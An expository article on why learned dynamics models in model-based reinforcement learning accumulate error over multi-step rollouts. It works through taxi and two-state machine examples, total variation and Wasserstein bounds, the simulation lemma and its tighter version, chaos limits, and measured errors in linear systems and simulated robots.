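# Why learned models lose track of the future: compounding error and uncertainty in multi-step prediction for reinforcement learning

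## What a learned model predicts, one step and many steps ahead

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model of its environment, a function that predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action. It can then try actions in the model before trying them in the world. To predict more than one step ahead, the agent feeds each prediction back into the model to get the next one. The predictions usually get worse with more steps, and so do the estimates of how likely each future is.

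The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The agent then receives a number called the reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example, a taxi on a grid. A state records the taxi's row and column, its fuel level from 0 to 20, and whether the passenger is on board. The taxi can drive in four directions, pick up, drop off or refuel. Every attempted move burns one unit of fuel, even when traffic holds the taxi in place, which happens with probability 0.1. The reward is 20 for a drop-off at the destination, 10 for a pickup, −1 for each move, and −100 for an empty tank or an invalid action.

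A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it chooses action $a$ in state $s$. A value function gives the expected sum of future rewards from a state, or from a state and an action, usually discounted so that a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, in which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The value is a single number for the whole future, which makes it convenient for choosing between actions, but it doesn't show when anything will happen.

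A one-step model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, or a distribution over next states. It learns from transitions the agent has recorded, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. Training adjusts the model to maximize the probability it assigns to the recorded next states. For the taxi, a table of counts is enough. It can record, for example, how many attempts to drive north from a given cell left the taxi where it was. A robot with continuous joint angles and speeds almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so its model is usually a neural network, which can estimate what happens in states between the recorded ones. The one-step error is the model's prediction error when its input is a true state.

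A rollout is a simulated trajectory. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the next state, and that prediction becomes the input for the next step, up to a horizon of $h$ steps. In many real tasks the agent sees only part of the state, for instance through a camera image, and the model must first build an internal state from the history of observations, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Safe World Models*. That internal state can be wrong before the model predicts anything. The mathematics is simplest when the agent observes the full state.

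### What rollouts are for

*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) sorts the uses of a learned model into four groups. Planning methods search for a good sequence of actions inside the model. A common version, model predictive control, carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the real state that results. Dyna-style methods, based on an architecture Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, use rollouts as extra training data for an agent that also learns from real experience. Value expansion adds the predicted rewards over a few simulated steps to a learned estimate of the value of everything after them. Gradient methods differentiate through the rollout to find how a small change in the policy would change the predicted return. Wang and colleagues add a fifth use, evaluation, in which the model simulates candidate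 policies to test or rank them.

These uses tolerate error differently. A planner that replans at every step starts each forecast from the true state, so error doesn't carry over from earlier forecasts. A policy trained on simulated data may never use the model again once it is in use, but it can keep the data's biases. In both cases, optimisation makes the effect of model error worse, because a search for actions with a high predicted return also finds actions whose return the model overestimates. This is called model exploitation. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how one-step predictions can look accurate on average while rollouts distort value estimates enough for the policy to exploit the model's errors.

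A value estimate requires only a sum of expected rewards, in which some errors may cancel. But to predict whether the taxi will run out of fuel around step ten, we need the state distribution at that step, which is the probability of each possible state given the present state, the action and the policy.

### The exact rule for the state distribution

Write $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $p_h(s)$ for the probability that the environment is in state $s$ after $h$ steps. The first step follows directly from the present state $s_0$ and the chosen action $a_0$, so $p_1(s') = P(s' \mid s_0, a_0)$. From then on

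$$p_{h+1}(s') = \sum_{s} p_h(s) \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

The probability of $s'$ at the next step is a sum over every possible current state $s$ and action $a$. Each term multiplies the probability of being in $s$, the probability that the policy chooses $a$ there, and the probability that $a$ then leads to $s'$. If the agent follows a fixed plan, the planned action replaces the sum over actions. *Reinforcement Learning* combines the policy and the transition probabilities into one matrix, $T^\pi(s, s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) P(s' \mid s, a)$. If the row vector $p_h$ holds the state probabilities at step $h$, then $p_{h+1} = p_h T^\pi$, and hence $p_h = p_1 (T^\pi)^{h-1}$.

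This rule is exact. If the taxi drives east along a straight, empty road, then after three attempts it has advanced three cells with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$, two cells with probability 0.243, one with probability 0.027 and none with probability 0.001. In principle, the full problem is no harder. A grid of 25 cells would have 25 × 21 × 2 = 1,050 states, and a computer can easily handle the resulting matrix of about 1.1 million entries, most of them zero.

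With continuous states the sum over $s$ turns into an integral. Suppose the one-step model is a neural network that returns a Gaussian, a bell curve with mean $\mu_\theta(s)$ and covariance $\Sigma_\theta(s)$, and that a deterministic policy has already fixed the action in each state. Then

$$p_{h+1}(s') = \int p_h(s)\; \mathcal{N}\big(s';\, \mu_\theta(s),\, \Sigma_\theta(s)\big)\, ds.$$

The first prediction $p_1$ is Gaussian. At the second step, that Gaussian has to pass through the many nonlinear layers of $\mu_\theta$. The result belongs to no standard family of distributions, and no formula is available for the integral. The third step has to integrate over that result, and each further step adds another nested integral. If $\mu_\theta$ is linear and $\Sigma_\theta$ constant, however, the prediction stays Gaussian, and two short matrix formulas update it at each step. Chua, Calandra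 and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, call computing the expected reward along a trajectory in closed form "generally intractable". Dividing the state space into cells and going back to the sum works only for a small number of state variables, since ten variables with a hundred values each already give $10^{20}$ cells.

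Even without a closed form, one can estimate an event's probability under the model by drawing many rollouts from the network and counting how often the event occurs. If that probability is 0.1, 10,000 independent rollouts estimate it with a standard error of 0.003, however many dimensions the state has. Any errors in the model still carry over to the estimate.

### A point forecast and a distribution

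Many one-step models return a single next state, and the usual way to train them is to minimise the squared error. For an uncertain quantity $X$ and a forecast $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(X-c)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(X) + (\mathbb{E}[X]-c)^2.$$

The variance does not depend on $c$, so the best forecast by this measure is the mean. When the taxi tries to move one cell east, the mean is 0.9 cells east, where the taxi never ends up. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) illustrates the same effect with an artificial transition function whose distribution over next states has several separate peaks. A deterministic network trained with a squared-error loss learns the mean of that distribution.

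Losing this information can matter a good deal. Suppose the taxi has fuel for ten attempted moves and the gas station is nine cells away. On average, nine of the ten attempts succeed, so the mean forecast has the taxi arriving just as the tank empties. But the taxi falls short whenever two or more attempts fail, which happens 26 per cent of the time.

A low squared error also does not show that a model has the distribution right. For example, three models might predict a single move that takes the agent a full cell with probability 0.9 and leaves it standing still with probability 0.1. Model A always predicts 0.9 cells and has an expected squared error of 0.09, the lowest possible. Model B always predicts a full cell and scores 0.10. Model C returns the true distribution, but if the test compares only its mean with the outcome, it scores 0.09, the same as model A.

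Total variation distance separates them. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions $p$ and $q$ give to the same event, and for a countable set of states it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p, q) = \max_{E} |p(E) - q(E)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s} |p(s) - q(s)|.$$

The distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. Model C is at distance 0 from the true distribution, model B at 0.1, and model A, which tied for the lowest squared error, at 1. Frauenknecht and colleagues use this distance to measure the mismatch between model and environment when they bound how much the return a model predicts can exceed the real return. But the measure ignores how far apart two states are. If a robot arm is certain to stop at one point and the model gives all its probability to a point a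 millimetre away, the distance is still 1. Methods from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving probability from one place to another as efficiently as possible, do account for how far apart states are.

A network can also learn a distribution directly, though predicting a spread does not guarantee that it models the distribution well. Chua and colleagues' network outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian, which they consider reasonable if the randomness has a single peak. The taxi's move has two peaks, so the best-fitting Gaussian, with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.3, puts nearly all of its probability on positions where the taxi cannot be.

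### Two kinds of uncertainty

Traffic on the grid is random, and more data will not make it predictable. This randomness in the environment itself is called aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, so more data reduces it. After ten attempted moves, the estimate of the true failure rate of 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.095, and in 35 per cent of cases all ten moves succeed, so a table of counts would put the failure rate at zero. After 1,000 moves the standard error is below 0.01, but each move still fails with probability 0.1.

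Epistemic uncertainty exists even where nothing is random. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* shows this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a distribution over possible functions, applied to a noise-free curve. After three observations, the prediction is clearly wrong on one side, where it extrapolates, and the 95 per cent band around it only roughly reflects the remaining uncertainty. After ten observations, the prediction mostly matches the curve.

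A single network that outputs a variance can capture aleatoric uncertainty but not epistemic uncertainty, and Chua and colleagues warn that this variance takes arbitrary values for inputs far from the training data. To address this, they train an ensemble of networks, each on a different resampling of the same data. The networks' predictions agree where data are plentiful and tend to diverge where data are missing, so their disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

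### Three sources of error, and a claim to test

A forecast of the state distribution many steps ahead can be wrong because the model is wrong at each step. Suppose a table of counts gives the taxi a failure rate of 0.05 when the true rate is 0.1. The total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions after one move is only 0.05. But applying the exact rule to this model gives the taxi with ten units of fuel a 9 per cent chance of not reaching the gas station, when the true chance is 26 per cent. The calculation uses only familiar states and exact arithmetic, so the whole gap comes from the one-step error.

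The model may also receive inputs unlike its training data. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) distinguishes this problem from systematic error within the training distribution. It can arise because the policy may lead into parts of the state space that the recorded data do not cover. It can also arise during a rollout, when predictions are fed back into the model. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a paper on predicting the flight of quadrotor drones, writes this as a recursion in which the input at each step differs from the true state by the error accumulated so far. In the taxi example, if a forecast of 0.9 cells is fed back into a network trained only on whole cells, nothing in the training data determines the output.

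The third source is the method used to carry uncertainty forward, which can make the forecast wrong even when the one-step model is perfect. Chua and colleagues distinguish methods that keep only the mean, those that keep a set of random samples, and those that force the distribution into a fixed family such as the Gaussian. If the taxi's model has the correct failure rate, but a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance replaces the distribution of cells covered in ten attempts, the forecast gives a 50 per cent probability of covering fewer than nine cells. The true probability is 26 per cent. Sampling can also distort the forecast, as Frauenknecht and colleagues found with a one-dimensional random walk. The standard way of drawing rollouts from an ensemble considerably overstated the walk's randomness because it treated uncertainty about the model as chance in the environment.

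Ruggeri and colleagues claim that models of the next-state distribution "cannot accurately predict state distributions at future time steps", because uncertainty is difficult to propagate and errors compound. They want to explain why an agent chose an action by showing what the action is likely to bring about and when. They conclude that rollouts are too unreliable for this, and instead estimate the expected outcome at each future step directly.

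The claim is too broad if taken literally. In the taxi example, enough driving gives a nearly correct table of transition probabilities, and applying the exact rule to that table gives nearly correct state distributions at any step up to the end of the trip. Ruggeri and colleagues compute the true values for their experiment by dynamic programming from the known probabilities, but object that this does not scale to large or continuous problems. The claim is convincing for those problems, where the models are neural networks and there is no table to fall back on. Even then, "accurately" is meaningless unless we specify the number of steps ahead, the acceptable error and the intended use.

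## A two-state machine and the bounds on error growth

A machine either works or is broken. At each step, a working machine breaks with probability 0.10, and a broken machine stays broken. A learned model of this machine is correct except that its breakdown probability is 0.12. There are no actions to choose, so the exact rule for the state distribution reduces to a power. The machine still works after $h$ steps with probability $0.9^h$, and the model's forecast is $0.88^h$.

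After one step the two probabilities differ by 0.02, which is also the total variation distance between the two distributions. The gap grows to a peak of about 0.071 at step 9. After ten steps the true probability is 0.349 and the forecast is 0.279, a gap of 0.070, and by step 50 the gap is down to 0.0035.

To see why, write $D_h$ for the gap after $h$ steps. It follows the recursion

$$D_{h+1} = 0.88\, D_h + 0.02 \times 0.9^h.$$

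The first term is what remains of the old error. It shrinks because when the model predicts a breakdown too early, the real machine will probably break before long anyway. The second term is new error, which arises only while the real machine is working, because the model predicts a broken machine's behavior correctly. At step 9 the gap loses 0.0085 of old error and gains 0.0077 of new error, so it begins to shrink.

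Whether the forecast at step 50 is good depends on its use. An error of 0.0035 is negligible for someone who only wants to know whether the machine will probably be broken. But for someone who wants the probability that it has survived, the forecast of 0.0017 is about a third of the true value, 0.0052. The ratio between the two probabilities grows at every step, even while the difference shrinks.

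### Adding up the errors

For most environments we can't calculate the gap exactly, but we can bound it. Fix a policy, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the model's next-state distribution and the true one. Write $T$ for the true transition matrix under the policy and $\hat T$ for the model's. If $p_h$ is the true state distribution and $\hat p_h$ the forecast, then

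$$\hat p_{h+1} - p_{h+1} = (\hat p_h - p_h)\,\hat T + p_h\,(\hat T - T).$$

The first term applies the same transition matrix to two different distributions. This can't increase the total variation distance between them. Under a shared matrix, the probability of any event at the next step is an average over the current states, and averaging can't make a difference larger than it already was. The second term starts from the true distribution and compares one step of the model with one step of the world, so it adds at most $\varepsilon$. The distance therefore grows by at most $\varepsilon$ per step, and since no total variation distance exceeds 1,

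$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\hat p_h, p_h) \le \min\{1, h\varepsilon\}.$$

For the machine, the bound is 0.20 at step 10, almost three times the actual gap. At step 50 the bound reaches 1, so it no longer rules out any gap.

Part of the slack comes from using the worst state's one-step error in the second term instead of the average over the states that the environment visits. The machine is increasingly likely to be in the broken state, where the model is right, so using the average lowers the bound at step 10 from 0.20 to 0.13. The rest of the slack comes from treating old errors as permanent.

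### From state probabilities to values

An agent that uses a model to compare policies needs a bound on the error in the model's value estimates. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved such a bound in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* and named it the simulation lemma. Their algorithm explores an unknown environment while keeping a table of estimated transition probabilities, and it must determine when the estimates for a state are accurate enough to rely on.

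Suppose the environment has $N$ states, and let $G$ be the largest possible return over $T$ steps, where $T$ is long enough that discounting makes later rewards negligible. The lemma guarantees that the model's value for any policy is within $\eta$ of the true value if every transition probability and expected reward in the table is accurate to within an amount of order $(\eta/(NTG))^2$. To prove it, Kearns and Singh set aside paths that include a very unlikely transition, since these contribute little to the return. On every other path, each of the model's transition probabilities is within a factor of $1 \pm \Delta$ of the true one, so its probability for the whole path is within a factor of $(1 \pm \Delta)^T$. They choose the required accuracy so that this factor stays close to 1.

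The number of visits that each state needs grows with the fourth power of $NTG/\eta$, so halving the permitted error multiplies the number of visits by 16. This requires a lot of data, but the growth is polynomial. If the model's error had to shrink exponentially with the horizon, learning a model for long-term planning would be infeasible even with a finite table.

Later authors usually state the lemma in terms of the distance between next-state distributions, and this version follows from the additive bound. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the model predicts them correctly. The expected reward at step $t$ then differs between model and world by at most the total variation distance at that step, which is at most $t\varepsilon$. Discounting and adding up gives

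$$|V - \hat V| \le \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, t\varepsilon = \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Errors in the predicted rewards add a separate term. Over $H$ steps without discounting, the same sum is $\varepsilon H(H-1)/2$, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accordingly refers to a "horizon-squared" compounding error. The square appears because the state distribution's error grows at most linearly and the value adds up the errors of all the steps.

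Now suppose the machine earns a reward of 1 at every step in which it works, including the current one, and let $\gamma = 0.99$. Its true value is 9.17 and the model's estimate is 7.76, so the error is 1.41. The simulation lemma gives an upper bound of 198 on this error. Values in this setting must lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so the error could never exceed 100 anyway, and the bound tells us nothing about it.

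### A tighter bound

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces this excess to double counting. The usual proof assumes that the model misplaces another $\varepsilon$ of the total probability at every step, including probability it has already misplaced. After enough steps, the misplaced probability adds up to more than 1.

They instead track the overlap between the two distributions, $\sum_s \min(p_h(s), \hat p_h(s))$, which equals 1 minus their total variation distance. Only probability that still overlaps can go wrong for the first time, and at each step at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of it remains. The overlap after $h$ steps is therefore at least $(1-\varepsilon)^h$, and

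$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\hat p_h, p_h) \le 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^h.$$

For small $h\varepsilon$ this is nearly the same as $h\varepsilon$, but it approaches 1 gradually and never passes it.

| Steps | Machine works (true) | Machine works (model) | Gap | Overlap bound | Additive bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.880 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.681 | 0.048 | 0.059 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.387 | 0.316 | 0.071 | 0.166 | 0.18 |
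| 10 | 0.349 | 0.279 | 0.070 | 0.183 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.078 | 0.044 | 0.332 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.0052 | 0.0017 | 0.0035 | 0.636 | 1.00 |

Summed over all steps with discounting, the overlap bound gives a new limit on the value error,

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, this bound is 66.4 and the older bound is 198. With $\gamma = 0.9$ they are much closer, at 1.5 and 1.8. An agent that adopts the policy with the highest value in its model loses at most twice the newer bound compared with the best policy.

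Lobel and Parr also prove that their bound can't be improved, using another two-state machine as the example. This machine never breaks, but the model predicts that it breaks with probability $\varepsilon$ per step. With the numbers above, its true value is 100 and the model's estimate is 33.6, so the error is 66.4, which equals the bound. The one-step error is 0.02 for both machines, yet the value error is only 1.41 for the machine that breaks with probability 0.10. So even if we know the exact size of the one-step error, we know little about the value error.

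The tightness result rules out a better bound that uses only the one-step errors and the discount factor, but a bound that also uses some property of the environment can be much lower. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) therefore goes too far in taking the result to suggest that improvements must come from how a model learns and not from a better analysis of the gap.

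One such property is how quickly the influence of the environment's starting state fades. Suppose that each step of the true process reduces the distance between any two starting distributions to at most $1-\alpha$ times its previous value. *Perturbations of Markov Chains* (Rudolf, Smith and Quiroz, 2024) shows that if the model and the world start from the same distribution, the error after $h$ steps is at most $\varepsilon \min\{h, 1/\alpha\}$. This bound stops growing after about $1/\alpha$ steps, because the effects of the earliest errors have largely faded by then. The machine that breaks with probability 0.10 has $\alpha = 0.1$, so its gap can never exceed 0.20. The machine that never breaks has $\alpha = 0$, so its bound keeps growing with $h$.

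If a mechanic repairs a broken machine with probability 0.3 per step, and the model has this probability right, the machine's long-run probability of working is 0.75, while the model predicts 0.714. This gap of 0.036 persists but doesn't grow, and it is within the theorem's limit of 0.05.

### When errors are distances

Total variation distance ignores how far apart two states are, so it is of little use for a robot whose model returns a single next state. For continuous states, we would rather know how far the prediction is from the true state and how this distance grows.

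Let $f$ be the true dynamics, $\hat f$ the learned one-step model, and $e$ the largest distance between their outputs for the same input. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of $\hat f$, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Both trajectories start from the same state and follow the same fixed sequence of actions. If $d_h$ is the distance between the predicted state $\hat s_h$ and the true state $s_h$, then

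$$d_{h+1} = \|\hat f(\hat s_h) - f(s_h)\| \le \|\hat f(\hat s_h) - \hat f(s_h)\| + \|\hat f(s_h) - f(s_h)\| \le L\,d_h + e.$$

The old error can grow by a factor of $L$, and the new step adds at most $e$. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) uses this recursion to argue that one-step accuracy controls the quality of planning only indirectly. Starting from $d_0 = 0$, it gives $d_1 \le e$, then $d_2 \le e(1+L)$, and in general

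$$d_h \le e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{h-1}) = e\,\frac{L^h - 1}{L - 1},$$

or simply $he$ when $L = 1$.

Over 50 steps, the constant $L$ matters far more than the one-step error $e$. With $L = 0.5$ the bound is about $2e$, because each old error halves at every step. With $L = 1$ it is $50e$, and with $L = 1.1$ it is about $1{,}164e$. If the one-step error is a millimetre, the bounds are about 2 millimetres, 5 centimetres and 1.16 metres.

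We can also split the error by comparing the model with the world at the predicted state and then using the Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics. The formula is the same, so we can use whichever constant is smaller. But using the constant of the true dynamics requires the one-step error to be small at states the model predicts, which may be unlike anything in its training data. With the model's own constant, the error only has to be small at the true states.

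When a policy reacts to the state, the predicted and true trajectories no longer receive the same actions. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) allows for this by replacing $L$ with $L(1 + L_\pi)$, where $L_\pi$ is the Lipschitz constant of the policy and $L$ now also covers changes in the action. The resulting bound is still valid but can be far too high. Suppose the state is a single number that follows $s' = 1.1s + a$, and the policy is $a = -0.5s$. The formula gives a growth factor of $1.1 \times 1.5 = 1.65$. But the policy counteracts the drift, so the state follows $s' = 0.6s$ and old errors shrink by 40 per cent per step. Good policies are often meant to stabilise a system, and a bound that multiplies the two constants can't account for that effect.

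### From points to distributions

For random environments, the Wasserstein distance, a measure from optimal transport, extends this idea to distributions. If each distribution is a pile of sand spread over the states, it is the smallest average distance we have to move the sand to turn one pile into the other. For a point forecast that is off by 1 millimetre, the Wasserstein distance is 1 millimetre.

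For the taxi that advances one cell with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays put, a model that always predicts 0.9 cells has a Wasserstein distance of 0.18 cells from the true distribution. A model that always predicts a full cell has a distance of 0.1 cells, so it is better by this measure, although its squared error was higher.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the recursion carries over to distributions. If the one-step Wasserstein error is at most $\Delta$ for every state and action, then after $h$ steps the Wasserstein distance between the forecast and the true distribution is at most

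$$\Delta\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{h-1}),$$

where $L$ is the smaller of the constants for the model and for the environment. The action sequence is fixed in advance here too. The theorem also requires that the model work by drawing one of several deterministic functions at random, with probabilities that may depend on the action but not on the state, and that each function have a finite Lipschitz constant. The bound is exact for deterministic linear models, so no smaller bound holds for all models.

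Their example shows how quickly the bound can become useless. In a small grid world, an attempted move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to either side with probability 0.1. The four functions are the moves up, down, left and right. Their constant $L$ is 2, since an obstacle can block a move from one cell but not the same move from the neighbouring cell, which leaves two adjacent positions two cells apart. The bound after ten steps is therefore $1{,}023\Delta$, although positions in a small grid are never more than a few cells apart.

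The corresponding bound on the value error contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma L)$ and is finite only if $\gamma L < 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $L = 1.1$ is already too large.

Asadi and colleagues report benefits from limiting the Lipschitz constant during training. But if the real system stretches distances, a model that can't will make larger one-step errors. For example, a model with $L = 0.9$ trained to imitate $s' = 1.1s$ is off by at least 0.2 for each unit of distance from the point where the two agree. A smaller constant therefore helps only if the error growth it prevents outweighs the one-step error it adds.

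### The limit set by chaos

In some systems, errors typically grow quickly, not just in the worst case. A system is chaotic if nearby states typically separate exponentially fast while all states remain within a limited range. Predicting such a system far ahead requires a perfect measurement of its present state, even with a perfect model.

Suppose the distance between two nearby states doubles each step, and the measurement of the starting state is off by one millionth. After 20 steps the error has grown by a factor of $2^{20}$, or about a million, to a size of about 1. If the full range of states also has size 1, the forecast of the path is useless. A measurement ten times as precise adds only $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ steps. Doubling the horizon from 20 steps to 40 would require a measurement a million times as precise. More training data can remove errors in the model, but this limit would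 remain.

A system's long-run distribution can be predictable even when its path is not. The doubling map takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, and drops the whole part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4 and then 0.8. Distances between nearby numbers double at every step. But from almost every starting point, the long-run fraction of time the sequence spends in any interval equals the interval's length, so it spends 30 per cent of its time between 0.2 and 0.5. Repeated doubling spreads a small initial uncertainty over the whole range, and dropping the whole part keeps the numbers between 0 and 1, so the starting point eventually stops mattering. A model that adds an extra millionth at every step can't predict the path after about 20 steps, but its long-run distribution is exactly right, because an even distribution stays even when a constant is added and the whole part is dropped.

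Some small errors do more harm. A computer that stores numbers in the usual 64-bit binary format rounds the starting value to a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. Repeated doubling turns every such fraction into exactly 0, usually within about 55 steps, and the simulated sequence stays there. The simulated long-run distribution is therefore completely wrong, even though the rounding error is less than one part in a quadrillion.

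A correct long-run distribution is also of limited use for explaining an action. If the distribution over states at step 100 no longer depends on the starting state, it no longer depends on the first action either, so the forecast for that step can't explain why the agent preferred one action to another.

### Worst-case and typical error

The bounds assume that every one-step error is as large as possible and pushes in the worst direction. Suppose instead that the errors in a one-dimensional system are independent, average out to zero and have standard deviation $e$. With a growth factor of 1, the error after 50 steps has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50}\,e$, or about $7e$, while the bound is $50e$. With a factor of 1.1, the standard deviation is about $256e$, while the bound is about $1{,}164e$. Cancellation reduces the error in both cases, but with a factor of 1.1 the error still grows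 exponentially. If a model has a consistent bias, its errors don't cancel, and the total can come close to the bound.

The Lipschitz constant is a worst case as well. A system might double distances in one half of its state space and multiply them by 0.4 in the other, with a trajectory that alternates between the halves. Its Lipschitz constant is 2, so the bound after 50 steps is about $10^{15}e$. But if the predicted and true states are always in the same half as each other, every two steps multiply an old error by 0.8, and the total error never exceeds $15e$.

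The bounds are also hard to evaluate for a neural network. A test set gives the average one-step error on recorded states, but the bounds need either the maximum over all states or the average over the states that the policy will visit. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives a simple upper limit on the constant of the whole network. Ten layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a limit of about 58, even if the network as a whole stretches distances very little.

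A low bound therefore guarantees low error if its assumptions hold, but the error can be low even when the bound is high. This matters for arguments against rollouts. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, use the additive bound, capped at 1, to argue that software agents should predict directly which of two programs will score higher, without first predicting how each program will run. Only their bound for the step-by-step method grows with the number of stages, but the direct method's bound contains its own prediction error, which could be larger or smaller. They also construct a case in which the step-by-step method always picks the worse program, but this happens because a restricted model is trained to predict mostly irrelevant details, not because errors accumulate. Ruggeri and colleagues claim that models of the next state can't accurately predict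 distant state distributions. If that claim rests on compounding error alone, supporting it would require measuring how fast the errors of actual learned models grow.

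## Measured errors in linear systems and robots

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured how rollout error grows while varying one property of the system at a time. Their main test system is linear. Its state has three variables, each action is a single number, and the next state is

$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + \omega_t, \qquad A = \begin{bmatrix} \rho & c_1 & c_2 \\ 0 & \rho & c_3 \\ 0 & 0 & \rho \end{bmatrix}.$$

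The matrix $A$ determines how the old state affects the new one, $B$ holds three numbers that determine how the action affects each variable, and $\omega_t$ is noise. Lambert and colleagues draw the entries $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, the entries of $B$, and the actions at random between −1 and 1. The noise lies between −0.01 and 0.01.

The number $\rho$ is the eigenvalue of $A$, which control engineers call the system's pole. If $\rho$ is between −1 and 1, the system is stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance eventually fades. If $\rho$ is above 1, disturbances grow exponentially.

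Even in a stable system, a disturbance can grow for a while before it fades. Let $\rho = 0.9$, $c_1 = c_3 = 0.5$ and $c_2 = 0$. A disturbance of size 1 in the third variable spreads to the second and then to the first, where it reaches a size of about 7 after 20 steps. It takes 167 steps to fall below 0.0001. Lambert and colleagues report that in their random systems with a pole of 0.9, the effect of the starting state took 168 steps on average to fall that low, compared with 22 steps for a pole of 0.5. The example system's Lipschitz constant is above 1, so the worst-case bound grows without limit even though every disturbance eventually fades.

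For each value of the pole, Lambert and colleagues trained neural networks on 100 trajectories and tested them on another 100. During each rollout, they gave the model the actions recorded in the test trajectory. They rescaled each state variable to a range of 0 to 1 and measured the squared error at every step, so an error of 1 means the prediction is off by about the whole range.

### What affected the error

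In stable systems, the error fell over the first few steps and then stayed constant, at about the same level for all poles below 0.25. The error rose sharply as the pole approached 1. With poles above 1, it grew too fast to plot.

More noise raised the error but didn't make it grow faster along the rollout. Removing the default noise made little difference.

Lambert and colleagues also increased the number of state variables from 3 to 9, 27 and 81, keeping the pole at 0.5. The error grew much faster in the larger systems. Each variable's next value is a weighted sum of other variables, and with 81 variables the absolute weights in the top row of $A$ add up to about 40 on average, compared with 1.5 for three variables. When they limited this sum to 3, adding variables raised the error somewhat but didn't make it grow faster. Since the pole was the same in all of these systems, it doesn't determine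 by itself how fast errors grow.

The comparison of model types also covered three simulated robots: a cart balancing a pole, a robot arm and a quadrotor. The models predicted either the next state or the change in state, and each was either a single network or an ensemble of five. No type was best on every system. On the linear system, neither the size of the network nor the amount of data beyond ten trajectories made much difference. For the robot arm, replacing each joint angle with its sine and cosine helped substantially, because it gives nearby angles such as 359 degrees and 1 degree similar values.

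Two much simpler models did about as well as the neural networks on the linear system. One was a linear model fitted by least squares, and the other always predicted a state of zero.

Supplying the recorded actions made prediction easier. The error on the simulated robots was about ten times as high when the policy instead chose its actions from the predicted states, as it must when an agent plans ahead.

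### Why the error levels off

Suppose that after many steps the forecast $X$ and the true state $Y$ have become independent draws from the same long-run distribution, with variance $V$. Their expected squared difference is then

$$\mathbb{E}[(X-Y)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) = 2V.$$

Always predicting the mean of the distribution gives an error of only $V$. Bach, Crisan and Ghil (2024), in *Forecast error growth*, give the same result for weather forecasts, and say that a forecast has lost all skill once its error reaches $V$. The error can't keep growing because the states stay within a limited range.

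A one-variable system shows how this happens. Let $s_{t+1} = 0.9\,s_t$ plus independent noise with mean zero, and suppose we know the system exactly and draw the starting state from its long-run distribution. The best point forecast after $h$ steps is $0.9^h s_0$. A sampled rollout adds random noise of the right size at each step, and a "no change" forecast repeats $s_0$. The table gives the expected squared errors of all three as multiples of $V$.

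| Steps | Best point forecast | Sampled rollout | No change | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 1.30 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 1.97 | 1.76 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 1.00 |

From step 4 onwards, always predicting zero beats the sampled rollout, and from step 7 it also beats the no-change forecast. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) describes the same pattern for weather. The root-mean-square error of a no-change forecast starts lower than that of the long-run average but ends up $\sqrt{2}$ times as high.

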